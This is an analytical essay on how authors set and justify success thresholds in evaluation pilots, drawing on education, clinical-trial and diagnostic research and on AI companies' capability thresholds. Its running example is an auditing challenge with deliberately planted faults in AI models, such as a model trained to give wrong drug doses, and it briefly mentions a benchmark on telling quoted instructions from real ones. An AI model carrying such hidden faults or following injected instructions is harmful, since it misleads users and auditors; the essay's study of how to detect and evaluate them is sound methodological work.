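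Results for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, are harder to interpret. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* covers 101 models, of which 81 had never been externally validated. The other 20 had 32 external validations between them. The usual measure of such models is the c-statistic, which for survival is roughly the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median fall in the c-statistic between development and validation was only 0.029, though the largest was 0.290.

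The median fall was small, at 0.029, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if outsiders chose the patients and did the analysis. Of the 32 validations, 22 appeared in the same study as the model, so they were external only in that they used new data, not new researchers. The reviewers also judged all 32 to be at high risk of bias.

A test by outsiders can find problems that matter for decisions. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* cites an independent test by Collins and Altman of two scores for heart disease risk, QRISK2 and Framingham. They found that Framingham's predicted risks were systematically wrong, that there was no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use, and that different thresholds were needed. The paper also warns against treating external validation as a formality, since a test on a small or unrepresentative sample can be misleading. In its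 view, a model developed on a large, representative dataset may not need immediate external validation if the internal checks were sound.

### Are authors' measures simply better aligned?

An author can reply that a larger effect on their own test is not evidence of inflation, because their test matches what the programme teaches more closely than the independent one does. For example, a state mathematics test might have 50 questions, only two of them on fractions. If a programme that teaches fractions raises pupils' success on those questions from 50% to 80%, it adds only 0.6 of a mark to the average score. A reader of the state results might conclude that the programme had failed, although it had improved pupils' fractions as intended.

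This objection is partly right. An independent test can be too insensitive to detect a real improvement, and being written by outsiders doesn't make it the correct measure. Gilbert and Soland accept that independent tests can be under-aligned in this way, just as researchers' tests can be over-aligned.

A test closely aligned with a programme supports claims only about the material it covers. Unsurprisingly, *Measures inherent to treatments in program effectiveness reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2011) found much larger effects on tests of material taught only to pupils in the programme than on tests of material that both the programme and comparison groups had studied. The larger effects show that pupils learned what the programme taught them, but not that the programme was a better way to teach mathematics or reading in general.

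Wolf and Harbatkin's results weaken the objection for broader claims. If authors' tests were only more sensitive measures of the same skill, their scores should be closely related to scores on independent tests after accounting for measurement error. Instead, the effects suggested that the two kinds of test measure constructs that overlap only slightly. An effect on an author's test can therefore be real but a poor guide to the effect on an independent test. Wolf and Harbatkin question whether officials who must improve results on independent tests should base decisions on authors' tests.

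The planted-fault challenge's organisers could make the same defence by saying that they designed their faults to require skilled auditing, while outsiders might choose faults that are trivial or impossible to find. That would be a good reason to keep their cases, but it would limit their claim to faults of the kind they planted.

### Do independent studies differ in other ways?

Authors and outsiders may also get different results because they are running different studies. A method's authors know how to set it up, and a developer may give schools more help than they would normally get. Independent studies may therefore find weaker results partly because outsiders use the work badly. Buchka and colleagues expect authors' greater familiarity with their own methods to favour new methods even without selective reporting.

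The better studies rule out some of these differences. Buchka and colleagues compare the same two methods in both settings, so general improvement in methods over time cannot explain the gap. Wolf and colleagues compare evaluations of the same programme. Part of Wolf and Harbatkin's analysis compares results within a single study, where the programme and setting are the same but the test differs. However, nobody assigned authors and outsiders to these studies at random, so a gap cannot be attributed entirely to bias.

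Even if the difference has an innocent explanation, the authors' result may not hold for other users. If a method works well only when its inventors operate it, their figure may be accurate for them, but most users will get the outsiders' figure. The same is true of an evaluation protocol that other laboratories are supposed to adopt.

### Applying this to evaluation protocols

Most of this evidence concerns methods and treatments. The studies of risk assessment tools are more relevant, but they are about predicting what people will do. None of the studies looked at pilots of AI evaluation protocols, so it is an inference that authors' results for their own protocols are also too favourable. This inference seems reasonable because the suggested causes (selective reporting, unequal checking for errors, and tests built around the thing being tested) can all occur in a pilot.

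A gap of 0.14 SD in pupils' test scores has no obvious equivalent in a count of correct verdicts, so the effect could be larger or smaller for evaluation protocols. Someone who proposes a classification method can often test it on public data that others have labelled, but the organisers of the planted-fault challenge built the cases, wrote the answer key and chose the thresholds, which gave them more ways to influence the result.

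Authors who test their own work may also bias scores in the other direction. Developers of a new programme want high scores, but developers of a new benchmark may want current models to do badly on it, so that it looks difficult and worth using. Their choices could then push scores down. The challenge's organisers would probably be happiest with a result in between, since a perfect score would make the task look too easy and a score near chance would make it look impossible. An independent run could therefore undermine the pilot if its scores were much higher or much lower.

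## Where a success threshold comes from and what justifies it

The planted-fault challenge required at least 14 correct verdicts out of 20 and a kappa of at least 0.6, but its organisers could as easily have required 12 or 17 verdicts. Authors usually take such numbers from a convention in their field, from their own data or from a panel of experts. They can also work backwards from the decision the score will inform, which takes more effort but gives other people something definite to check.

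### Conventions

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. On this scale, the challenge's kappa of 0.68 is substantial.

Landis and Koch described their divisions of the kappa scale as "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent wording for one example, in which two neurologists had sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the records from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Both values count as "fair" agreement, although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

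The same label can also describe scorers of different ability, because kappa depends on the number of categories as well as on the scorers' accuracy. Suppose two scorers each choose the right category 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and all categories are equally common. Their expected kappa is 0.49 (moderate) with two categories and 0.66 (substantial) with five.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces the Landis and Koch bands but warns that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.68 might be adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of explanations, but it would be a poor basis for disqualifying a team because of one explanation.

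Conventions do have one advantage. If authors name the convention before they collect data, they can't have fitted the threshold to their results.

### The pilot's own data

Authors can also pick whichever threshold works best on the data they have collected. Suppose the teams in the challenge had rated each model from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be faulty. The organisers would need a cut-off above which a rating counts as a verdict of faulty. If they used the answer key to choose the cut-off that gave the most correct verdicts, they would partly be fitting it to chance features of these 20 models. The number of correct verdicts would then probably overstate how accurate the verdicts would be on other models.

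Choosing a cut-off using the same data that measure a test's accuracy tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect in simulated studies of diagnostic tests. The studies chose the cut-off that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the test catches) plus specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears) minus 1. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. The bias grew as samples shrank, so it should be larger in a pilot with 20 models.

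Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found the same problem in real data. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies as the full population and repeatedly drew smaller studies from it. When each small study chose its own best cut-off, it overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. A cut-off fixed beforehand produced no such bias. They also cite an earlier study of a postnatal depression scale, in which the apparently best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 across samples of 100 people.

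Small samples are normal in studies of depression screening. Levis and colleagues mention a review of 172 such studies with a median of 194 participants, about 20 of whom had depression. About three-quarters of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the authors recommended their own. The practice is common elsewhere too. *Determining the elastography strain ratio cut off value*, a review of a measure for telling benign from malignant breast lesions, found that 62 of 65 studies derived the cut-off from their own data.

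Selective reporting adds to the problem. An abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* compares published results for the depression questionnaire with the full data from 13 studies. Eleven of the 13 had published results for the standard cut-off of 10, where the published and full data gave similar sensitivity. Only three to six had published results for any other cut-off, and the two estimates of sensitivity then differed by 5 to 15%. The conventional cut-off helped here because most authors reported it whether or not it made their results look good.

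A pilot's data can still suggest a threshold to test on new cases.

### Expert panels

Educational testers often ask a panel to set the pass mark, or cut score. One common procedure is the Angoff method, which dates from 1971. Questionmark (2013), a company that sells assessment software, divides it into five steps: select the raters, have them take the test, have them rate each question, review the ratings, and determine the cut score.

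In the rating step, each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score the judge would expect this candidate to get. The cut score is the average of these sums across the panel, usually after the judges have discussed their ratings.

In the planted-fault challenge, a judge would imagine a barely competent team of auditors. The judge might give it a 0.9 chance of catching each of four obvious faults, a 0.6 chance of catching each of six subtle ones, and a 0.7 chance of clearing each of the ten clean models. These chances add up to 3.6 + 3.6 + 7.0, or 14.2. If the panel's totals averaged 14.0, the organisers would have the same threshold of 14 as before, but with a record of how the judges reached it.

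In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie recommend a panel of 10 to 15 judges, with training and practice. The panel proposes a provisional cut score, and policymakers with the authority to set the operational score may then adjust it, for instance because they would rather pass a borderline student than fail one. When the people who wrote a test set its threshold themselves, they fill both the panel's role and the policymakers'.

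A panel of judges takes a lot of time for a small pilot. Zieky and Perie's example, which covers two subjects and six school grades, requires 312 days of judges' time and 96 days of staff time. Even one panel of 13 judges meeting for two days would take 26 days of judges' time, perhaps more than the four teams in the challenge spent on their audits.

The judges also need relevant experience. Teachers can imagine a borderline nine-year-old because they have taught many children of that age, but few people have watched enough teams audit AI models to know what a barely competent team would miss. A general description of the standard helps only a little. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), for example, expects a "proficient" fourth-grade reader to draw inferences from a text and connect it to personal experience. Teachers could agree on that description and still disagree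 about how many questions such a reader should get right.

A panel of judges also accepts the test as it is. If teams can recognise planted faults by traces of how the organisers made them, the judges may set a sensible pass mark on a test that measures the wrong skill.

### The costs of a wrong decision

Someone who plans to act on a score can ask how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a laboratory can inspect a model at length before releasing it. Inspecting a clean model wastes a week, which counts as 1 unit of loss. Releasing a faulty model without inspection counts as 9 units.

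Let p be the probability that the model is faulty. Skipping the inspection has an expected cost of 9p, and ordering it has an expected cost of 1 − p, since it is only a mistake if the model is clean. The laboratory should inspect when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 0.10. In general, with C_miss for the cost of a missed fault and C_alarm for the cost of a false alarm, the rule is:

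act if p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

This leaves out the ordinary cost of inspecting a faulty model and assumes that the inspection would find the fault. Many people would find 10% surprisingly low, because it means that inspecting is worthwhile even if nine out of ten inspections find nothing.

The same reasoning appears less formally in medicine. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for a dangerous or fast-growing disease, even if it produces many false positives, and high specificity when the treatment itself is risky. The Youden index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

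The ratio of 9 to 1 is still a judgment, and people with different interests will choose different ratios. A developer bears the loss from a delayed release, while its users may suffer most of the harm from a missed fault. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the laboratory should inspect when p is above 25%, and at 99 to 1, when p is above 1%. But the disagreement is now about how much harm each error does, which people can investigate.

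### How the mix of cases changes the result

The cost rule requires the probability that a model is faulty given a team's verdict. The teams in the challenge caught 8 of 10 faulty models and cleared 8 of 10 clean ones, so their sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. A verdict of "faulty" was also right 80% of the time in the pilot, but only because the organisers had planted faults in half of the models. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that percentage would be lower if fewer of the models were faulty.

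Suppose that outside the pilot only 5% of models are faulty. Of 1,000 models, 50 would be faulty, and the teams would catch 40 of them. They would also report faults in 190 of the 950 clean models. A verdict of "faulty" would be right in 40 of 230 cases, or about 17%.

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* makes the general point that predictive values like this one depend on how common the condition is. Studies often use equal numbers of cases and non-cases anyway, for convenience. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, for example, lists its assumption of 50% prevalence as a limitation and explains that most of the earlier studies it followed had equal groups.

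Under the laboratory's costs, the teams are more useful when 5% of models are faulty than when half are, even though the probability that a "faulty" verdict is correct falls from 80% to 17%. At 5%, a "clean" verdict lowers the probability of a fault to about 1%. The 10% threshold lies between 1% and 17%, so the laboratory should inspect the models judged faulty and skip the rest. When half of the models are faulty, a "clean" verdict still leaves a 20% probability of a fault, so the laboratory should inspect every model and would gain nothing by hiring the teams. With this sensitivity, specificity and cost ratio, the verdicts are useful only if between about 3% and 31% of models are faulty.

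The number of correct verdicts also doesn't show which mistakes a team makes. The next table compares three teams that would each judge 16 of the pilot's 20 models correctly. It shows the consequences of their mistakes over 1,000 models if the laboratory followed every verdict.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct verdicts in the pilot | Cost if 5% are faulty | Cost if 50% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
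| 0.8 | 0.8 | 16 of 20 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 16 of 20 | 380 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 16 of 20 | 180 | 1,800 |

If 5% of the models are faulty, inspecting none of them would cost 450 and inspecting all of them 950, so any of the three teams would save money. The cautious team, which never raises a false alarm, would save the most. If half are faulty, inspecting all of them would cost 500, and only the team that catches every fault would cost less.

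A threshold based on the decision would therefore be quite different from "at least 14 of 20". For a laboratory that expects 5% of models to be faulty, verdicts are worth following if the false-alarm rate is less than about 0.47 times the share of faults caught. The teams caught 0.8 of the faults, which puts the limit at about 0.38 (0.47 × 0.8), and their false-alarm rate of 0.2 is well below that.

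However, ten clean models are too few to show whether a verdict of "faulty" is reliable enough to justify an inspection. The 95% confidence interval for a specificity of 8 out of 10 runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. If sensitivity stays at 0.8 and 5% of models are faulty, the chance that a verdict of "faulty" is right could be anywhere from 7% to 63%. A 7% chance would not justify an inspection. The calculation also assumes that the teams catch unplanted faults as often as planted ones, which the pilot did not test.

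### Are all cut scores arbitrary?

The cost rule still depends on someone's estimate of the costs and of how many models are faulty. Educational testers have argued since the 1970s about whether any pass mark, or cut score, can avoid such dependence. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1978) concluded that all the usual methods of setting cut scores were arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. According to *Standard setting I* (2025), a training module, he called the process "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". He thought testers should either make the process less arbitrary or find ways to use test results without cut scores.

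His critics, including Block and Popham, mostly replied that a standard can rest on judgment without being capricious. For example, the panel for a licensing exam can decide what to consider based on the exam's purpose, which is to protect the public. *Cut scores and democracy* attributes a different defence to Popham and Scriven, that a cut score is justified by its use in improving education, whatever its technical merits. The paper acknowledges that this summary may be unfair to them.

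Glass seems to have been right that there is no correct pass mark for testers to discover. *Standard setting I* describes how a growing number of specialists stopped treating a cut score as an estimate of a true value. One of them, Shepard, described the standard as a construct in the judges' minds. Zieky and Perie also hold that there is no purely objective way to set a cut score.

Some thresholds are still better than others. Zieky and Perie advise testers to check a cut score after at least one round of use. Testers can see whether failure rates are far from what anyone expected, whether outstanding students are missing the top level, and whether the levels match students' school grades. They can also look for the benefits policymakers predicted and for unexpected harm. A cut score that fails outstanding students is bad, even if nobody can say exactly what the right one would be.

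The planted-fault challenge could use evidence of this kind. The laboratory may find that its 5% is wrong once it has inspected enough models, and the 9 to 1 ratio may look wrong after the first serious fault reaches users. Both are arbitrary premises in Glass's sense, but the laboratory can correct them from experience. The organisers can't do the same for their figure of 14 because they stated no premises for it.

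Glass's alternative of having no cut score also suits many pilots. If nobody has to make a decision yet, the organisers can report the teams' sensitivity and specificity, and readers can judge for themselves how much each kind of error matters. A threshold becomes more useful when the decision to go ahead with a full study depends on the result.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Thresholds have much larger consequences in some AI companies' safety frameworks, where they mark the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found that companies had set thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often relied on internal tests that outsiders can't check.

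For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would add severe expected harm. Anthropic had no cyber threshold because it first postponed setting one and then dropped the category.

Anterola and colleagues compare two models released in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy obliged the company to take precautions, though it could still choose to.

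A company that writes a threshold also gets to interpret it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns significant help with creating novel biological or chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic believes many existing models already meet this threshold if it is read literally. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Claude Opus 4.7 did not cross it. It said that the literal wording does not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. That reading may well be sensible, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide what it means after the test.

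A precise number can make a result look more precise than it is. In Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people write biological protocols, Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the preregistered threshold of 2. The trials were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether the true factor was above 2.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum for cyberattacks. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. They chose zero because a company could more easily dispute a figure such as 5%. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't trigger the rule. But with the type of interval they name, the lower end is above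 zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky attempt is still enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The number of attempts is therefore effectively part of the threshold, and they are right to insist on fixing it.

They also tried to derive a threshold from costs, by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. Most of the inputs are their own estimates, and the model relies on a figure for worldwide cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so they keep their proposed minimum independent of the dollar calculation. They set no minimum for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. Costs may be the best justification for a threshold, but only when there is enough evidence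 to estimate them.

For AI systems that speed up AI research, the verdict can depend on the choice of threshold alone. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's refers to a doubling. Anterola and colleagues estimate that between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend. The same estimate could be reported as well short of five times or as more than double. It does not show that Mythos crossed Anthropic's threshold, because it covers only 134 days, whereas Anthropic explains doubling in terms of a full year's progress and also wants evidence that automation is responsible.

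### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which OpenAI defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

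OpenAI set the goal before seeing the results. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the September deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. But the goal's definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive, so a wide range of results would satisfy it.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation now uses 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. As eWeek notes, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates, which are more relevant, generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

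The definition allows interventions, since the system works "under human direction". But if OpenAI had required the system to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention, the system would have failed over that period even if every task had succeeded, because fewer than half of the successes were unaided. Neither standard is obviously right for an intern, who would also need help.

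OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. It calls its measurements preliminary, describes its methods and hopes that the field will develop shared standards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist was at the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, so the announcement was not simply boasting.

OpenAI doesn't name any decision that depends on having an automated intern. If the milestone were a condition for letting agents run experiments unsupervised, outsiders could consider the consequences of a failed task and work out how reliable the system needs to be. Without such a decision, they can check whether OpenAI applied its definition correctly, but they have little basis for judging whether the standard was high enough.

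## What a self-set threshold in a pilot can show

The planted-fault challenge's pilot was worth running even though it couldn't establish the organisers' main claim. They didn't know beforehand whether the teams would finish or whether two scorers would read the scoring rule the same way. A pilot can answer such questions, and the authors are often the best people to set the thresholds for them. If they need at least three teams to make a full study worthwhile, it hardly matters that they chose that number themselves.

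A pilot can also reveal broken test cases. A team might discover that a model meant to give wrong drug doses gives correct ones because the extra training didn't work. The organisers could then fix that case before it spoiled a larger study.

Setting a threshold also makes the authors decide in advance what would persuade them to stop. If they publish it before the run, everyone can see when they miss it. Clinical researchers have thought about these uses of thresholds for longer than AI researchers have, and have documented how often they go wrong.

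### Progression criteria in clinical trials

A definitive trial, the full-size trial that tests whether a treatment works, can take years and still fail because too few patients join or too many drop out. Researchers therefore often run an external pilot first, a small separate trial whose data don't count towards the definitive one. They decide whether to go ahead based on rules fixed in advance, called progression criteria, such as recruiting at least half of the eligible patients.

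*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends a widely used guideline on reporting trials to cover pilots. It treats a pilot as a way to find out whether the definitive trial can and should be done, and how. A pilot usually has too few patients to show whether the treatment works, so that question is left to the definitive trial. Researchers have often ignored this limit. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 54 pilot and feasibility studies from 2007 and 2008, 81% of which tested hypotheses about clinical outcomes. Claiming validity on the strength of 20 cases in an AI pilot is a similar mistake.

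The guideline asks authors to report any criteria they set in advance for deciding whether or how to proceed. One of its examples is a pilot of a programme to train family doctors in prescribing antibiotics. The investigators wanted at least 50% of the medical groups they contacted to take part, but only 24% did. They concluded that they needed to change the protocol, but not necessarily that the trial was infeasible.

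Eldridge and colleagues think criteria are often better treated as guidelines than as strict thresholds, partly because a small pilot can miss a threshold by chance. They add that it may help to include people independent of the trial team when discussing possible changes. This seems wise, since a team that has reached only half of its own target has a motive to call the problem fixable.

Mellor, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 160 publications from 2018 and 2019 that reported progression criteria, of which 123 were protocols and 37 were results of completed pilots. Only 12 of the 160 reported who had set the criteria, and only 44 gave any reason for them. The criteria most often covered recruitment (in 71% of the publications) and keeping patients in the trial (in 66%). Other things that can make a trial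 fail, such as patients disliking the treatment, appeared much less often.

Of the 37 completed pilots, 17 met all their criteria, but 30 teams said that a definitive trial was feasible or that they intended to run one. Another 17 pilots clearly missed at least one criterion, and 12 of those teams still considered a definitive trial feasible. This optimism may have been reasonable, because 28 of the 30 optimistic teams planned to change the design, so most had presumably learned something from the pilot. But only three of the 37 teams decided against a definitive trial. Criteria that so rarely stop a trial may help teams see what to repair, but they are not a serious hurdle.

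### Traffic lights

Some researchers use two thresholds instead of one. A result below the lower threshold is red, meaning the trial isn't feasible. A result above the upper threshold is green, meaning the trial is feasible. A result between the two is amber, meaning the trial might be feasible with changes.

Lewis and colleagues turn this system into a statistical test. In their example, dietitians give nutritional treatment to children with cystic fibrosis. The researchers would consider the trial infeasible if 50% or fewer of the children received the correct treatment plan, and would be satisfied with 75%. They need 34 children in the treatment group for a 90% chance of ruling out a rate of 50% or less when the true rate is 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly ruling it out when the true rate is 50%. Up to 17 correct plans is red, 18 to 25 is amber, and 26 or more is green.

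Even a satisfactory process will often get an amber result. If the true rate is exactly 75%, the chance of green is only about one half, because the observed rate is about as likely to fall below 75% as above it.

For a pilot with several criteria, Lewis and colleagues recommend basing the decision on the worst signal. This is cautious, but it makes a good trial more likely to fail. If each of five independent criteria has an 80% chance of ruling out an unacceptable rate when the process is acceptable, the chance that all five do so is only 0.8⁵, or 33%.

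### When separate criteria decide no better than a coin

In *A hypothesis test of feasibility for external pilot trials*, Wilson, Walwyn and colleagues (2019) found a more basic problem that separate criteria can have. They re-examined a pilot of psychotherapy for children with conduct disorders, which had one criterion each for recruitment, attendance at therapy sessions and follow-up. All three affect the definitive trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a treatment effect of a given size. Wilson and colleagues therefore called a trial feasible if its power would be at least 80%, and infeasible if it would be 65% or less.

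The researchers then searched the possible sets of three thresholds. With 30 participants per group, keeping the risk of approving an infeasible trial to 10% meant accepting a 90% risk of stopping a feasible one. Approving trials at random 10% of the time would have given the same error rates without a pilot. Larger pilots made the error rates worse.

This happens because a good rate on one measure can make up for a poor rate on another. The next table applies Wilson and colleagues' power formula to four imaginary trials. Each can approach 1,000 eligible patients and stops recruiting at 514.

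| Trial | Recruitment | Follow-up | Adherence to treatment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 76% | 95% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| C | 42% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| D | 42% | 76% | 85% | 62% |

Trials A, B and C are feasible, and D isn't. The three feasible trials all pass only if the thresholds are no higher than 42% for recruitment, 76% for follow-up and 85% for adherence, but D passes at those levels too. Raising any threshold enough to stop D would also stop A, B or C. More data can't solve this, because the rule would misclassify the same trials even if the researchers knew every rate exactly.

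The comparison with a coin describes the worst case. Wilson and colleagues take the highest risk of error across all feasible trials, and across all infeasible ones. Separate thresholds would do better with trials that are clearly good, or clearly bad, on all three measures, but a researcher who has just finished a pilot doesn't know which kind of trial it was.

Their solution is to estimate power from the three rates together and set a single threshold for it. With 30 participants per group, this reduces the risk of stopping a feasible trial to 44%, and the risk of approving an infeasible one is 9%. With 50 per group, the first risk falls to about 23% and the second stays at 9%.

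The planted-fault challenge would have this problem if its organisers set separate thresholds for sensitivity and specificity. The laboratory that expects 5% of models to be faulty, and counts a missed fault as nine units and a false alarm as one, would benefit from a team with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.6, or from a team with those values swapped. Thresholds of 0.6 for each measure would admit both teams, but also one that scored 0.6 on both. Following that team's verdicts would give an expected loss of 560 units per 1,000 models, compared with 450 for inspecting nothing. A single threshold on expected loss would exclude that team.

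Separate thresholds make sense when meeting one requirement can't compensate for missing another. If only one team finishes, the study fails even if the scorers agree extremely well.

Any rule can lead to several kinds of mistake. Wilson, Wason and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions*, distinguish going ahead with an infeasible trial, discarding a promising treatment, and making unnecessary changes. They propose assigning a loss to each mistake and choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. To use this method, the challenge's organisers would have to say how much worse it is to waste the money for a full study than to abandon a good protocol. Even a rough answer would be a better reason for a threshold than the organisers have given for 14.

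### What 16 correct verdicts out of 20 show

The challenge's pilot was so small that chance could easily have affected its result. With 16 correct verdicts out of 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for the teams' accuracy runs from about 56%, which is only a little better than flipping a coin, to about 94%, which is excellent.

The chance of reaching the threshold of 14 depends on the teams' true rate of correct verdicts:

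| True rate | Chance of at least 14 correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | over 99% |

The threshold is good at screening out teams that guess, but a team that is right only 60% of the time would pass one pilot in four.

Suppose the organisers had used traffic lights instead, with 60% as unacceptable and 80% as acceptable. Their 16 correct verdicts are exactly 80%, so the signal would be green. But teams with a true rate of 60% would get 16 or more right about 5.1% of the time, so the result doesn't quite rule out 60% at the usual 5% level. The tables in Lewis and colleagues show that the organisers would need 45 to 48 models, depending on the method, for a 90% chance of ruling out 60% when the true rate is 80%.

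These calculations treat the 20 verdicts as independent, which they probably aren't. Each team gave five verdicts, and a strong team will tend to get most of its five right. For a claim about auditing teams in general, 20 verdicts from four teams therefore contain less information than 20 verdicts from 20 teams. A standard approximation is:

effective number of verdicts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of verdicts, m is the number per team, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two verdicts by the same team. If ρ were 0.2, which is only a guess, the 20 verdicts would be worth about 11 independent ones. The interval for 9 correct out of 11 runs from about 48% to 98%, so it no longer excludes guessing. If every team got all five verdicts right or all five wrong, the organisers would have only four independent observations.

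Chance also affects the agreement between the scorers. With only 20 explanations, a rough 95% interval for the kappa of 0.68 runs from about 0.35 to 1, so the pilot met its threshold of 0.6 without showing that the scorers' long-run agreement is that high. The organisers can reasonably conclude that the scoring rule isn't hopeless, but they should measure agreement again on more explanations.

### Why a miss tells more than a pass

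Missing an easy threshold changes the probability that a protocol is valid more than meeting it does. In the earlier example of an easy threshold, a pass raised that probability from 0.50 to 0.54, while a miss lowered it to 0.20. The likelier result must change the probability less, because the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the starting probability. In that example, a pass was expected 87.5% of the time.

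The asymmetry depends on how hard the threshold is. With the harder threshold from the same example, a pass raised the probability to 0.89 and a miss would lower it to 0.18, so both results are informative. But self-set thresholds are often easy, and authors usually test their own protocol under the best conditions. If it fails anyway, other people will probably have at least as much trouble with it.

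Some thresholds concern requirements for a valid protocol, such as agreement between scorers. Missing one of these is a serious objection to the protocol, while meeting it only removes that objection. Readers also have less reason to suspect selective reporting when authors report a failure, because few people would make a special effort to report one.

A miss can still be bad luck. Teams with a true rate of 80% would fall short of 14 about 9% of the time, and teams with a rate of 70% would do so 39% of the time. A miss also doesn't identify the cause. The teams might be unskilled, the faults might be too subtle for anyone to find, or the instructions might have been confusing. The organisers would need to investigate these possibilities before running the pilot again, and simply lowering the threshold would discard what they had learned.

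### What preregistration adds

Readers can tell that a pilot missed its threshold only if they know what the threshold was before the results came in. Preregistration gives them a dated public record of it. Without one, they have to trust the authors' account, and evidence from the clinical pilots suggests that this is often the case. Mellor and colleagues found that 22 of the 37 completed pilots had no progression criteria in their earlier protocol or registration. Another four had criteria that differed from those eventually reported, and the change was explained in only one of the four.

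Some teams may have fixed their criteria in a funding application or another unpublished document. There is more reason to doubt this for six completed pilots whose peer reviewers remarked that the submitted manuscript contained no progression criteria, although the published versions had them. Authors who add criteria at that stage already know which targets they have met.

Preregistration protects against a moved threshold, but it can't make planted faults resemble the ones that arise by accident.

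A registered rule can still be a bad one. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell instructions they should follow from text they should only read, such as a command quoted on a web page. For a planned second study, Reynolds fixed pass marks in advance. The rule required, among other things, that the lower end of the 95% interval for the main effect be above 0.20. Before collecting any of the study's data, Reynolds withdrew the rule as a mistake, because only unusually large estimates would pass and these would exaggerate the effect on average.

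The challenge's threshold has the same fault. If the teams' true rate were 60%, the pilots that reached 14 would average about 74% correct. Someone who read only those pilots would think the teams were much better than they are, even if every organiser had registered the threshold.

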